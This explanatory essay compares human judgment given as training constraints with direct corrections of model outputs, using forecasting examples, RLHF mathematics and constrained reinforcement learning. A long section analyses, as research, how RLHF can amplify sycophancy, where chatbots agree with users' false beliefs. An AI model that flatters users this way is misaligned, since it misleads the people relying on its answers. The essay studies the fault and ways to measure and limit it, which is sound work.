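# Human judgment as training constraints versus direct corrections of model outputs

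## Two ways for human judgment to enter a trained system

People can shape a machine-learning system in two ways. A *training constraint* is a general requirement, set by people, that a model must meet during training. An *output correction* is a human judgment about one output: an edit, an override, or a label that records which of two outputs is better. Companies that forecast demand and developers of robots and chatbots use both, though each field has its own names for them. The two methods differ in how much the system gains from people's knowledge and in how far people's mistakes spread.

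A planner at a food manufacturer has to forecast next week's sales of one product and knows that a promotion is about to start. Her software uses only past sales and forecasts 1,000 units. She can raise that figure by hand, for example to 1,300, which forecasters call a judgmental adjustment. Or she can flag every past week in which a promotion ran and let the model estimate the effect of promotions. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe the usual form of such a model. It uses the logarithm of sales, so the estimated effect is a percentage uplift that suits both small and large stores. If past promotions raised sales by 30 per cent, the model also forecasts 1,300, and it will adjust for the next promotion once she flags it.

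The two figures match only because the planner's judgment happens to agree with the sales history. If the promotion came with a television campaign that no earlier one had, she could account for it in a hand adjustment, but a plain promotion flag could not represent it. If she were merely optimistic, her adjustment would reflect that too. Companies often forecast promotions by hand, and in *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions*, Trapero Arenas, Pedregal and Fildes (2013) used a manufacturer's weekly data to examine whether a statistical model could do this instead.

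The flag belongs with constraints in this comparison because it reflects a judgment about promotions in general, and the model still produces next week's number. It is not strictly a constraint, since the estimated uplift can still be zero. A rule that the estimated uplift may never be negative would be a constraint.

Developers of a chatbot that agrees too readily face a similar choice. For example, a user might suggest a wrong answer, saying it is probably right, and the chatbot confirms it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this fault under both treatments. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common way of training a chatbot on people's preferences. Under the ordinary treatment, annotators compare a reply that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user and mark the better one, and training makes the chatbot more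 likely to give replies like those they marked. This helps if annotators favour correction, but it can make the fault worse if they lean towards agreement.

The alternative is to require that, when a user's message conveys a false belief, the trained chatbot agrees no more often than the model that training started from. Shapira and colleagues prove that exactly one model meets this requirement while staying as close as possible to the result of ordinary training. Developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty for agreement, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, from each reply's score. Applying the penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement, and any real detector will make errors because users often only imply their opinions. Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot under the requirement.

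### What a person judges, and what becomes of the judgment

People often conflate two questions about human judgment. The first is whether the judgment is about a general requirement or a single output. The second is whether people apply it once, to the output in front of them, or use it in training, where it also changes later outputs. The questions are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

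| | Acts on outputs, leaves the model unchanged | Goes into training |
|---|---|---|
| **General requirement** | Rules in a filter that blocks or replaces outputs | Training constraints, rules and constitutions used in training, promotion flags |
| **One particular output** | Overrides, judgmental adjustments, edits that nobody logs | Demonstrations, preference labels, edits that become training data |

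The term "constraint" has an exact meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the most common version:

$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \xi$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the rule the system uses to choose its actions. $V_r$ is the average reward it collects, $V_c$ is the average of some unwanted behaviour, and $\xi$ is the threshold that people set. A limit on an average allows occasional bad episodes. Other versions in the survey require the limit to hold with certainty at every step, so people who want "safety" still have to decide which kind of limit they mean. People can also write constraints in formal logic or ordinary language.

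A constitution is a written statement of principles that developers use to produce or grade a model's training data. It shares a constraint's generality but does not guarantee that the trained model will comply. A rule can also be applied outside the model, as a filter that acts on every output without training the model.

In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) survey 141 papers and draw a similar distinction. They separate feedback about instances of behaviour, such as preferences and demonstrations, from feedback about features of behaviour, such as constraints. In their running example, the owner of a household robot can say that she disliked how it just cleaned a table, or that wooden surfaces of this type always need a special cleaner. They also separate feedback on behaviour a person has observed from feedback on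 behaviour she has to imagine. Someone labelling an output can see it, whereas someone writing a rule must imagine the cases it will apply to, including those where it will give the wrong result. Their framework covers only feedback that a system learns from, so it excludes the planner's one-off override.

### Training from human feedback

Preference labels do not fit neatly in the row for single outputs, because training applies them beyond the outputs that annotators judged. A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the standard next steps in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Developers first train the model to imitate demonstrations, which are good answers written by experts. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's replies and record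 which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to score any reply. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards high-scoring replies, using prompts that annotators may never have seen.

The link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is a logistic function of the difference:

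$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If replies A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance that an annotator prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it leads by two, 88 per cent. Training works backwards from annotators' choices to the scores, so if three annotators in four prefer A, the best-fitting lead is about 1.1 points. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every reply's score would change nothing.

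One way to derive the formula assumes that all judges share a single scale of quality. Each judge perceives a reply's true score plus a random error and picks the reply with the higher perceived score, so any disagreement is assumed to be noise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences. That seems fair, but the formula fits badly where annotators disagree because they want different things.

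Developers do not let the language model chase the score without limit. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. In the ideal solution each reply keeps its starting probability, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the total is one. Take two replies that are equally likely at the start, with scores one point apart. At $\beta = 1$ the better one ends with a probability of 73 per cent, and at $\beta = 0.5$ with 88. The labels are identical in both cases, and the developers' choice of $\beta$ decides how hard they push. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, uses the same relation to train on the labels directly, without a separate reward model.

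The drift penalty is itself a general requirement. Developers choose it without input from annotators, and it applies to every reply. Ordinary training from human feedback therefore already combines the two routes, although its general requirement is a penalty rather than a fixed limit.

### Preference labels and logged edits as mixed cases

An annotator judges only the two replies in front of her, but a reward model trained on her choice and thousands of others can score every possible reply, so it works like an unwritten rule. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to write that rule down. A language model reads a set of labelled pairs and proposes principles that might explain them. The method merges near-duplicates, tests how well each principle reproduces people's choices, and keeps those that do well. Later work suggests that short principles often need qualifying. *Open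 Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a step in which a language model sees the comparisons that a principle predicts incorrectly and adds conditions or exceptions, while preserving the correct predictions.

General requirements also enter through the instructions that annotators receive. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, as a question such as "Which best fits company policy?" suggests. They may supply evidence about the facts or about what their community thinks. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public. In the first role, annotators apply the designers' general requirements on their behalf, so designers can overrule any label they disagree with. If they overruled annotators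 who were supplying evidence, they would be discarding knowledge.

An edit can also be both a correction and training data. A user rewrites a chatbot's draft email because she needs the email, but developers can log the edit and train on it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) shows that one edit can be used in three ways. The original and edited texts form a preference pair, with the edited version preferred. The edited version alone serves as a demonstration. The amount of rewriting serves as a penalty, which is zero when the user changed nothing. Such data cost developers almost nothing to collect, but the user edits to suit herself, so training may pass her taste on to people who do not share it.

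The mathematics can make the terms even harder to tell apart. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) writes ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and descriptions as constraints on the reward. For example, if a person prefers one kind of behaviour to another, the preferred kind must receive at least as high a reward. A model trained on that reward may still behave badly, because these constraints apply to the reward and not to the behaviour itself, which is what a training constraint limits in the sense of Wachi and colleagues.

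### Two yardsticks

*Use of knowledge* is the gain in accuracy, or in meeting a requirement, per unit of human effort. Metz and colleagues treat gain and effort as separate qualities of feedback. Informativeness is how much information the feedback gives the system about how to change, and ease is how little time and thought the feedback takes to give. They expect a remark about a feature to apply more widely than advice on a single action, and demonstrations and descriptions to demand more concentration than quick reactions. Zeng and colleagues also report that demonstrations usually cost more to obtain than preference labels. Studies are hard to compare when one counts labels and another counts hours.

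Forecasters measure the gain from each step directly, using what Petropoulos and colleagues describe as Forecast Value Added, the change in accuracy that one step or person in the process brings about. They give an example from the consumer-goods company Newell Rubbermaid. A naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value, was 60 per cent accurate on average across products. The statistical forecast was 65 per cent accurate, but accuracy fell to 62 per cent after managers reviewed and adjusted it. The managers' step therefore had a value of minus three percentage points, not counting the time they spent on it.

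*Spread of bias* is the number of outputs that one mistaken judgment changes, together with the size of the change. Suppose promotions lift weekly sales from 1,000 units to 1,300, and the planner raises the forecast for one promotion to 1,500. The forecast is 200 units too high, but only for that week. Suppose instead that she flags five past weeks as promotions, but the company had cancelled one of those promotions and sales stayed at 1,000. The estimated uplift falls from 30 per cent to about 23, and the model now forecasts some 67 units too few for every future promotion. After three promotions the total error is about 200 units, and it keeps growing with each promotion until somebody corrects the flag.

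With the chatbot, too, an operator who wrongly rewrites one reply spoils only that reply. A wrong preference label changes the scores of many similar replies, but only slightly, because thousands of other labels also affect them. A wrong requirement can shift every reply it covers by the full amount. For example, if the detector in Shapira and colleagues' scheme misclassified a user's true belief as false, the penalty would make the chatbot less likely to agree with users who are right.

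### Random error and systematic bias

How much a mistake matters also depends on whether other judgments cancel it. *Random error* is inconsistency that averages out over many judgments, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button or answers differently after lunch. *Systematic bias* leans the same way across many judgments and survives averaging. If $n$ people judge independently, with a shared lean of $b$ and individual scatter of $s$, the expected squared error of their average is

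$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Suppose planners overestimate promotions by 100 units on average, with a standard deviation of 200. One planner's guess is typically about 224 units off. Averaging a hundred guesses reduces the error to 102, and adding more planners would not bring it below 100.

Training on many labels therefore averages out random error but keeps systematic bias. A single override is not averaged with other judgments, so both kinds of error affect the output in full, but only that output. A few people draft a written rule once, and an accident of wording, which would count as random error in a single label, becomes a systematic bias when the rule governs every output.

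Metz and colleagues describe how to measure inconsistency and bias in human feedback. Asking the same question several times reveals inconsistency. They expect comparisons between observed behaviours to be the most consistent form of feedback, and demonstrations, which people must create from scratch, to vary a good deal. To detect bias, such as a tendency to rate too generously or to favour long answers, researchers need reference cases whose right answers they know from another source, because repeating a question cannot reveal it.

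What counts as error depends on what the labels are for. Coyne argues that if annotators stand in for the designers, the designers can treat disagreement among annotators as statistical noise. If the aim is to learn what a community finds offensive, the disagreement is part of what is being studied, and averaging it away destroys information. In either case, agreement between annotators, a common check on label quality, does not protect against bias, because a prejudice that all the annotators share raises agreement just as accuracy does.

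## The mathematics of training under a constraint

The harm from a mistake in a training constraint depends on how training uses the threshold that people set. For the most common kind of constraint, a limit on an average, a short calculation gives the size of that harm.

The usual setting is a *constrained Markov decision process*. In each situation, or state, a system takes an action, and the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. Each action earns a reward and may incur several costs, one for each kind of behaviour that people want to limit. A delivery robot might earn reward for delivering parcels and incur one cost for blocking pavements and another for draining its battery. The goal of training is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward $V_r(\pi)$ among those that keep each expected cost $V_c(\pi)$ at or below its own threshold $\xi$.

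People have to choose the thresholds, so the units matter. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) recommends costs that equal one when a behaviour occurs and zero otherwise. The average cost is then the fraction of the time the behaviour occurs, so a threshold means something like "at most 2 per cent of the time". Other costs have no such natural scale. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier team that had to train a system without constraints first to find out which thresholds were reasonable.

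### Turning a limit into a price

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so the standard method folds the constraint into the reward. With one constraint, the combined quantity is the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda \, \big(V_c(\pi) - \xi\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which is never negative, acts as a penalty per unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps:

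1. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and improve the policy with any ordinary method, using the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
2. Measure the policy's average cost and change the multiplier to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(V_c(\pi) - \xi)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The penalty rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when the policy is strictly within it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes a common arrangement in which the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can adapt to each new penalty. People set the limit $\xi$, and the algorithm searches for the multiplier $\lambda$.

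### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot can behave in two ways. Behaviour A earns a reward of 10 and breaks a rule in 8 per cent of conversations. Behaviour B earns 7 and breaks the rule in 1 per cent. The limit is 2 per cent.

If the chatbot uses A in a share $p$ of conversations, it breaks the rule in $1 + 7p$ per cent of them and its average reward is $7 + 3p$. The limit allows $p$ to be at most $1/7$, so the best policy uses A in one conversation out of seven and has an average reward of about 7.43. Each additional percentage point of violations allowed would raise the average reward by 3/7, or about 0.43, which is the value of the multiplier.

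A developer might skip the constraint and simply subtract a fixed penalty for violations. The result depends on which side of 3/7 the penalty falls:

| Penalty per percentage point | Score of A | Score of B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.80 | 6.60 | Only A, with 8 per cent violations |
| 3/7 | 6.57 | 6.57 | A, B or any mixture |
| 0.45 | 6.40 | 6.55 | Only B, with 1 per cent violations |

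A's score exceeds B's by $3 - 7\lambda$, so A scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 3/7 and B does when it is above. At exactly 3/7, the one-in-seven policy ties with every other mixture of the two, so no fixed penalty singles out the right mixture.

People's errors therefore have very different effects in the two schemes. Setting the penalty at 0.40, about 7 per cent too low, leads to four times the permitted violations, whereas setting the threshold 7 per cent too high leads to violations of about 2.1 per cent instead of 2. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue more generally in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a hand-set weight has no straightforward relation to the behaviour it produces, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

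The example is not unusual. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that never randomises, but Roy and colleagues note that a constrained one may not. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, in which a patrolling agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. With almost any pair of fixed weights, the agent stays in one region forever or neglects one altogether. The only exception is the pair at which all policies score equally.

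### What the alternating updates do

In the chatbot example, let the penalty start at zero with a step size of 0.05. The learner picks A, which exceeds the limit by 6 percentage points, so the penalty rises to 0.30. A still scores higher, so the learner picks it again and the penalty rises to 0.60. B now scores higher and is one point under the limit, so the penalty falls by 0.05 a round until it reaches 0.40. The learner then picks A again, which raises the penalty to 0.70. From then on, six rounds of B alternate with one of A. Over a full cycle, violations average 2 per cent and reward averages 7.43, as in the best mixture, although no single round uses that mixture.

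If a policy keeps changing during training, developers may stop at a round where it breaks the constraint and release it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the sequence of policies meets the constraints over time and comes close to the best reward, but they warn that nobody can stop at an arbitrary round and assume the current policy is good. In a simulation in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard method ended on a policy that broke the constraint, while two damped versions ended on policies that met it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) found that changing the learning rate affected how fast a standard method oscillated, but not how widely. It also shows that averages can hide violations, because overly cautious rounds cancel out unsafe ones. An average over training is therefore poor evidence that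 a released model complies, so developers need to measure the model they release.

One remedy, from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, is to train a single policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and to keep updating the multiplier while the system is in use. In their simulation, the agent had to monitor four regions for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs. Another, from *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), is to smooth the updates with a controller used in engineering.

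Chatbot training already includes a remedy, the drift penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point. Suppose A and B are equally likely at the start and $\beta = 1$. The odds of A against B are then $e^{3 - 7\lambda}$, so each value of $\lambda$ gives one definite mixture, and $\lambda \approx 0.68$ gives the one-in-seven policy. For the same reason, the limit on agreement that Shapira and colleagues analysed has exactly one solution.

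All these methods rely on the right penalty existing. For any penalty, the highest Lagrangian that a policy can reach is at least as large as the best reward within the limit. In the example, this maximum is 7.60 at a penalty of 0.40, 7.45 at 0.45 and 7.43 at 3/7, where it equals the best permitted reward. Paternain and colleagues prove that this match, called a zero duality gap, exists whenever the rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare.

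Their proof uses the fact that policies can be mixed. For any two policies, there is a third whose average reward and costs lie any chosen fraction of the way between theirs, just as the chatbot can mix A and B. The result also holds approximately for neural networks, with an error that shrinks as the network gets better at imitating arbitrary policies. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the result can fail when people do not know the true environment and so want the limit to hold across a range of possible ones.

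### The price of a wrong threshold

The multiplier can also be used to calculate how an error in the threshold changes the reward. Suppose the chatbot's developers meant 2 per cent and entered 4. The trained chatbot then uses A three times in seven, and the reward rises by twice 3/7, to about 8.29. Violations double, from 20 to 40 in every thousand conversations, and stay there until somebody notices. Anyone who watches only the reward will mistake the error for an improvement. If the developers had entered 1 per cent, violations would have halved and the reward would have fallen to 7.

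Developers can use the same number to check whether they chose the right limit. At a limit of 2 per cent, each percentage point of violations avoided lowers the chatbot's reward by 0.43 points. The limit is too loose if the developers would accept a loss of five points for that reduction, and too strict if they would accept only a tenth of a point. Preference labels don't allow a comparable check because they don't show what would be lost under a stricter judgment.

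The multiplier accurately predicts the change in reward only near the current threshold. Suppose there is also a behaviour C that earns 4 and never breaks the rule. If the limit is tightened from 2 per cent to 0.5, the best policy splits its time equally between B and C and earns 5.5. The loss is about 1.9 points, whereas a multiplier of 3/7 would have predicted 0.64. Paternain and colleagues prove that the best reward is always a concave function of the thresholds. Each further step of loosening therefore gains no more reward than the step before, and each further step of tightening loses at least as much. Setting the limit too strictly can thus lose far more reward than the multiplier predicts. In the example, the limit no longer binds past 8 per cent, and the multiplier is zero.

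Developers can avoid the error by choosing the threshold after training. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, describe *budgeted* decision processes, in which training produces a policy for every possible threshold. People then look at the curve of reward against violations and pick a point on it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues think this suits many real systems better, because operators would often accept a small violation in exchange for a large gain. When the threshold itself is uncertain, *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) uses a strict and a lenient version that very probably bracket the true one. If the chatbot's developers know only that the right limit is between 1.5 and 3 per cent, they know that the best reward is between 7.21 and 7.86.

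### Limits on averages, on probabilities and on every case

So far we have treated each conversation as either breaking the rule or keeping it. When violations differ in severity, people must decide what to limit. Let $C$ be the total severity of the violations in one case, such as a conversation or an episode of driving.

| Limit on | Formula | What it guarantees | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
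| The average | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le \xi$ | The mean cost over many cases | A few terrible cases among many harmless ones |
| The probability of a violation | $\Pr(C > \tau) \le \alpha$ | At most a share $\alpha$ of cases exceeds $\tau$ | Any severity within that share |
| Every case | $\Pr(C \le \tau) = 1$ | No case exceeds $\tau$ | Costs up to $\tau$ |

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a model can satisfy a limit on average harm and still fail badly on a fixed share of cases. If the average harm may not exceed 1, a model can do harm of 25 in 4 per cent of cases and none in the rest. They propose limiting the share of cases instead. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on school mathematics, using a data set in which half the material was harmful. Their limit allowed the model to get noticeably worse on at most 5 per cent of a set of safety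 examples. The model gave harmful answers to 36 per cent of test prompts under the limit, compared with 64 per cent without protection, but its accuracy in mathematics was 27 per cent instead of 63. The limit only restricted how much worse the model could get, and the starting model had already given harmful answers to 35 per cent of the prompts.

It is hard to train directly against a limit on the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state, so developers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps per episode instead. Wachi and colleagues explain that this is safe because the probability is never greater than the expected number, so a limit on the expected number also limits the probability. But this limit can be much too strict. If a robot that strays into an unsafe zone always spends 50 steps there, a limit of 0.1 unsafe steps per episode allows it to stray in only one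 episode in 500, when people may have been content with one in ten.

Limiting each case separately protects better against rare disasters than limiting the average. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) fine-tuned small language models under both kinds of limit, using one multiplier for the average limit and a separate multiplier for each training example under the individual limits. On a safety task, the mean of the constraint measure among the worst 5 per cent of test cases was 0.31 with the average limit and 0.09 with individual limits. On a search-ranking task, the figures were 120 and 2.4. Tightening the average limit did not help with the worst ranking cases, because training met the tighter limit by improving further on the easy cases.

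Stricter limits usually reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues point out, but they did not always do so here. The model trained with individual limits refused every unsafe test prompt and lost 5 per cent on a measure of helpfulness, while the model trained with average limits lost 9 per cent at the same refusal rate. Training enforces such limits only on the training examples. Hounie and colleagues observed that compliance carried over to new cases, but they did not prove that it always will.

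A simpler method is possible when the limit is zero. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a small rule-checking program to describe forbidden sequences of actions. Before the system acts, the program checks the system's preferred action. If that action would complete a forbidden sequence, the system takes its next-best permitted action instead. This prevents every forbidden sequence as long as a permitted action always exists.

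### Limits that no policy can meet

If the chatbot has only A and B, no policy can satisfy a limit of 0.5 per cent. Training settles on B, which is half a percentage point over the limit, so the penalty keeps rising every round. Roy and colleagues observe that very large multipliers make learning unstable, and they rescale the multipliers so that all the weights add up to one. This keeps the multipliers from growing too large, but it leaves little weight for the main task while the constraint stays unmet.

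Some limits are infeasible only for certain inputs. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the risk of a false answer differs from question to question and stays high when a question is ambiguous or lacks context. It may then be impossible to keep the risk below a limit on every question, even though it is easy to keep the average risk below that limit.

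Constraints that are each reasonable can also be impossible to satisfy together. Hounie and colleagues require a model to refuse unsafe requests with at least a certain probability and safe ones with at most another. Suppose those probabilities are 99 and 5 per cent, and the model cannot tell a poisoner's question from a pharmacist's. It then refuses both at the same rate, and no rate satisfies both constraints. Under the alternating updates, both penalties grow until the reward hardly matters, and the model swings between refusing everything and refusing nothing. With equal step sizes, its refusal rate averages 52 per cent, which violates both constraints by the same margin. If the step size for the first constraint is twice as large, the average is 68 per cent. The step sizes therefore affect how refusing poisoners is weighed against answering pharmacists, even though nobody chose them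 as a value judgment.

Hounie and colleagues propose a more deliberate solution. They let the limit loosen for individual examples and add a penalty based on the square of each increase. Training can then cope with outliers or a rule that is too strict. But the rule also loosens wherever following it would do much harm to the main training objective, and such a case may be a true exception or a hard case where people most wanted the rule to hold. Developers must also choose the size of the penalty. For the chatbot's 2 per cent limit, a penalty of one point per squared percentage point would raise the limit to about 2.2 per cent, and a penalty a tenth as large would raise it to 4.1 per cent.

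### Which judgments fit into a constraint

A constraint suits people who know what limit they want but not how much reward would justify exceeding it. A bank's compliance officer may know that at most one letter in a thousand can omit a legal notice, without knowing how much customer satisfaction would justify an omission. The limit also takes priority over the reward. If behaviour A earned 20 instead of 10, a fixed penalty of 3/7 would switch the chatbot entirely to A, producing four times the permitted violations. Under the constraint, A's share would stay at one in seven and the multiplier would rise to 13/7. The basic method does not record a ranking among the constraints, as the two refusal rules show.

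People must still state the safety limits. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that operators and product managers often take these limits for granted and never specify them. Logs of past operation seldom show what the limits are, because they contain few violations.

A cost function counts every case that matches its definition, so it handles exceptions badly. *The Weakest Link* (2026) gives a small example, a method that trains a language model to reason and uses a teacher model's uncertainty as the cost of each fragment of text. Spaces and formatting marks would repeatedly exceed a limit on each fragment, because the teacher is often uncertain about them for harmless reasons, so the method limits the running average instead. People can write exceptions into a rule, and the programs that Quint and colleagues use can take account of what happened several moves earlier, but somebody has to foresee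 each exception.

A threshold also handles matters of degree poorly. Once the chatbot breaks the rule less than 2 per cent of the time, training doesn't reward further reductions, and the best policy breaks the rule as often as the limit allows. Someone who thinks 1 per cent is better than 2 cannot express that preference with a threshold alone. Developers can weight violations by severity, for example by counting a rude reply as 1 and a dangerous one as 10, or train a model on human labels to assign the weights. With those example weights, a limit on the average treats ten rude replies as equal to one dangerous reply, so people still have to choose an exchange rate, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

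## How an error in human judgment spreads through training

If developers set a threshold too high, they can calculate in advance how much extra rule-breaking to expect. An error in preference labels affects the chatbot less directly. It first distorts the reward model's scores, and optimising against those scores then changes the chatbot's answers. Shapira and colleagues trace one such error, labellers' preference for agreeable answers, through both stages.

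The analysis covers messages that convey a false belief and divides the chatbot's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. It defines sycophancy as the share of answers that agree, and shows when training raises that share above the starting model's.

### From labels to scores

A comparison between two agreeing answers gives no information about whether agreement beats correction, so the analysis relies on mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind. Let $P$ be the probability that a labeller prefers the agreeing answer in a mixed pair. The measure of the labellers' bias is the average log-odds over all such pairs:

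$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

The reward gap $\Delta$ is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that $\Delta = B$ when the labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has enough labels and flexibility to reproduce those choices exactly.

Suppose that for every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, labellers prefer the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time. The reward gap is then the log-odds, $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. Every agreeing answer has the same score, and every correcting answer scores about 0.20 less. Real scores vary within each group, but assuming equal scores keeps the arithmetic simple.

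If the labellers' choices do not fit the formula, the gap can have the opposite sign from the bias. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the bias is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07. They also prove that a large enough bias rules this out:

$$\Delta \ge B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities must lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If they lie between 10 and 90 per cent, a bias of 0.20 (a lean of only 55 per cent) guarantees a positive gap only when the predictions are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average, which is a demanding condition.

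Labellers may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement sounds kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute, the bias should be worse when users rate answers to their own questions than when strangers do. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

### From scores to behaviour

Recall that the ideal solution of ordinary training reweights each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$. Write $k = 1/\beta$ for the *optimisation strength*, so that a lower price of drifting means stronger optimisation. (The symbol $\beta$ in the paper itself stands for this strength.) Let $A$ equal one for an agreeing answer and zero for a correcting one. The central theorem gives the change in agreement:

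$$\Pr{}_k(A=1) - \Pr{}_0(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(A,\ e^{kr}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{kr}\big]}$$

The subscript 0 means the answers come from the starting model. Agreement rises if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights $e^{kr}$ than correcting answers, and falls if they tend to have smaller weights. The equation is exact for the ideal solution at any strength, but real training only approximates that solution.

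With equal scores within each group, training simply multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{k\Delta}$. The 55 per cent lean then has these effects:

| Optimisation strength | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Agreement if it starts at 50% | Agreement if it starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 55% | 6% |
| 5 | 2.73 | 73% | 13% |
| 10 | 7.44 | 88% | 28% |

A model that starts at 50 per cent matches the labellers' bias at strength 1 and exaggerates it at higher strengths. The result also depends on the starting model, because training can only reweight answers that the model already gives. If the model almost never agrees with a false belief, a small reward gap changes little.

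When optimisation is weak, the rise is roughly $k$ times the covariance between agreement and the score itself. In the example that covariance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.05$, which gives the correct rise of five percentage points at strength 1. At strength 10 the same approximation gives 50 points, but the true rise is 38. A second theorem shows that, in general, if the covariance is positive on average over a set of messages, agreement on that set rises at every strength up to some positive level, though the theorem guarantees no rise beyond it.

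Without the assumption of equal scores, the effect can change direction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correcting answer 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1 per cent. Labellers then choose agreement in 54 per cent of mixed pairs, yet the average log-odds are −0.09, so the average reward gap favours correction. Very weak optimisation lowers agreement slightly, but optimisation at strength 1 raises it from 50 to 57 per cent, because it almost eliminates the fawning answers and promotes the other agreeing ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that both kinds of reversal are possible. Neither a count of labellers' choices nor the average gap is therefore enough to predict the effect of strong optimisation.

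Developers can also use the scores without further training. In *best-of-N* selection, the starting model writes $N$ answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. Agreement then changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(A,\ U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. The proof assumes that there is never a tie for the top score. The 55 per cent example breaks this assumption, but the result is easy to find directly. The selected answer agrees with the user unless all $N$ answers correct him, so agreement is 75 per cent with two answers and 94 per cent with four. A lean of 51 per cent would have the same effect, because selection depends only on which score is higher. In practice, scores vary for many other reasons, which dilutes the bias. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of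 one within each group, choosing the best of 16 answers gives about 59 per cent agreement.

### Experiments with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested the second stage on factual questions from public collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. The user either hinted at a wrong answer while saying they were unsure, or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each message, the team generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of messages, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The proportion was similar for all three models.

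They then applied best-of-N selection to a version of the language model Llama 3 trained on demonstrations but not on preference labels. As $N$ increased, the model agreed more often on messages where agreement scored higher, and less often on those where correction scored higher. A version further trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' false beliefs more often than the version without it.

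These results support the claim that scores shape the chatbot's behaviour. They are weaker evidence about labellers, because the experiments did not measure any labeller's bias. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap between the two sets of answers may reflect an encouraging tone rather than agreement itself, because the sets came from different instructions. For most messages, the scores favoured correction, so optimising harder made the chatbot less sycophantic on those messages.

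### The same lean by other routes

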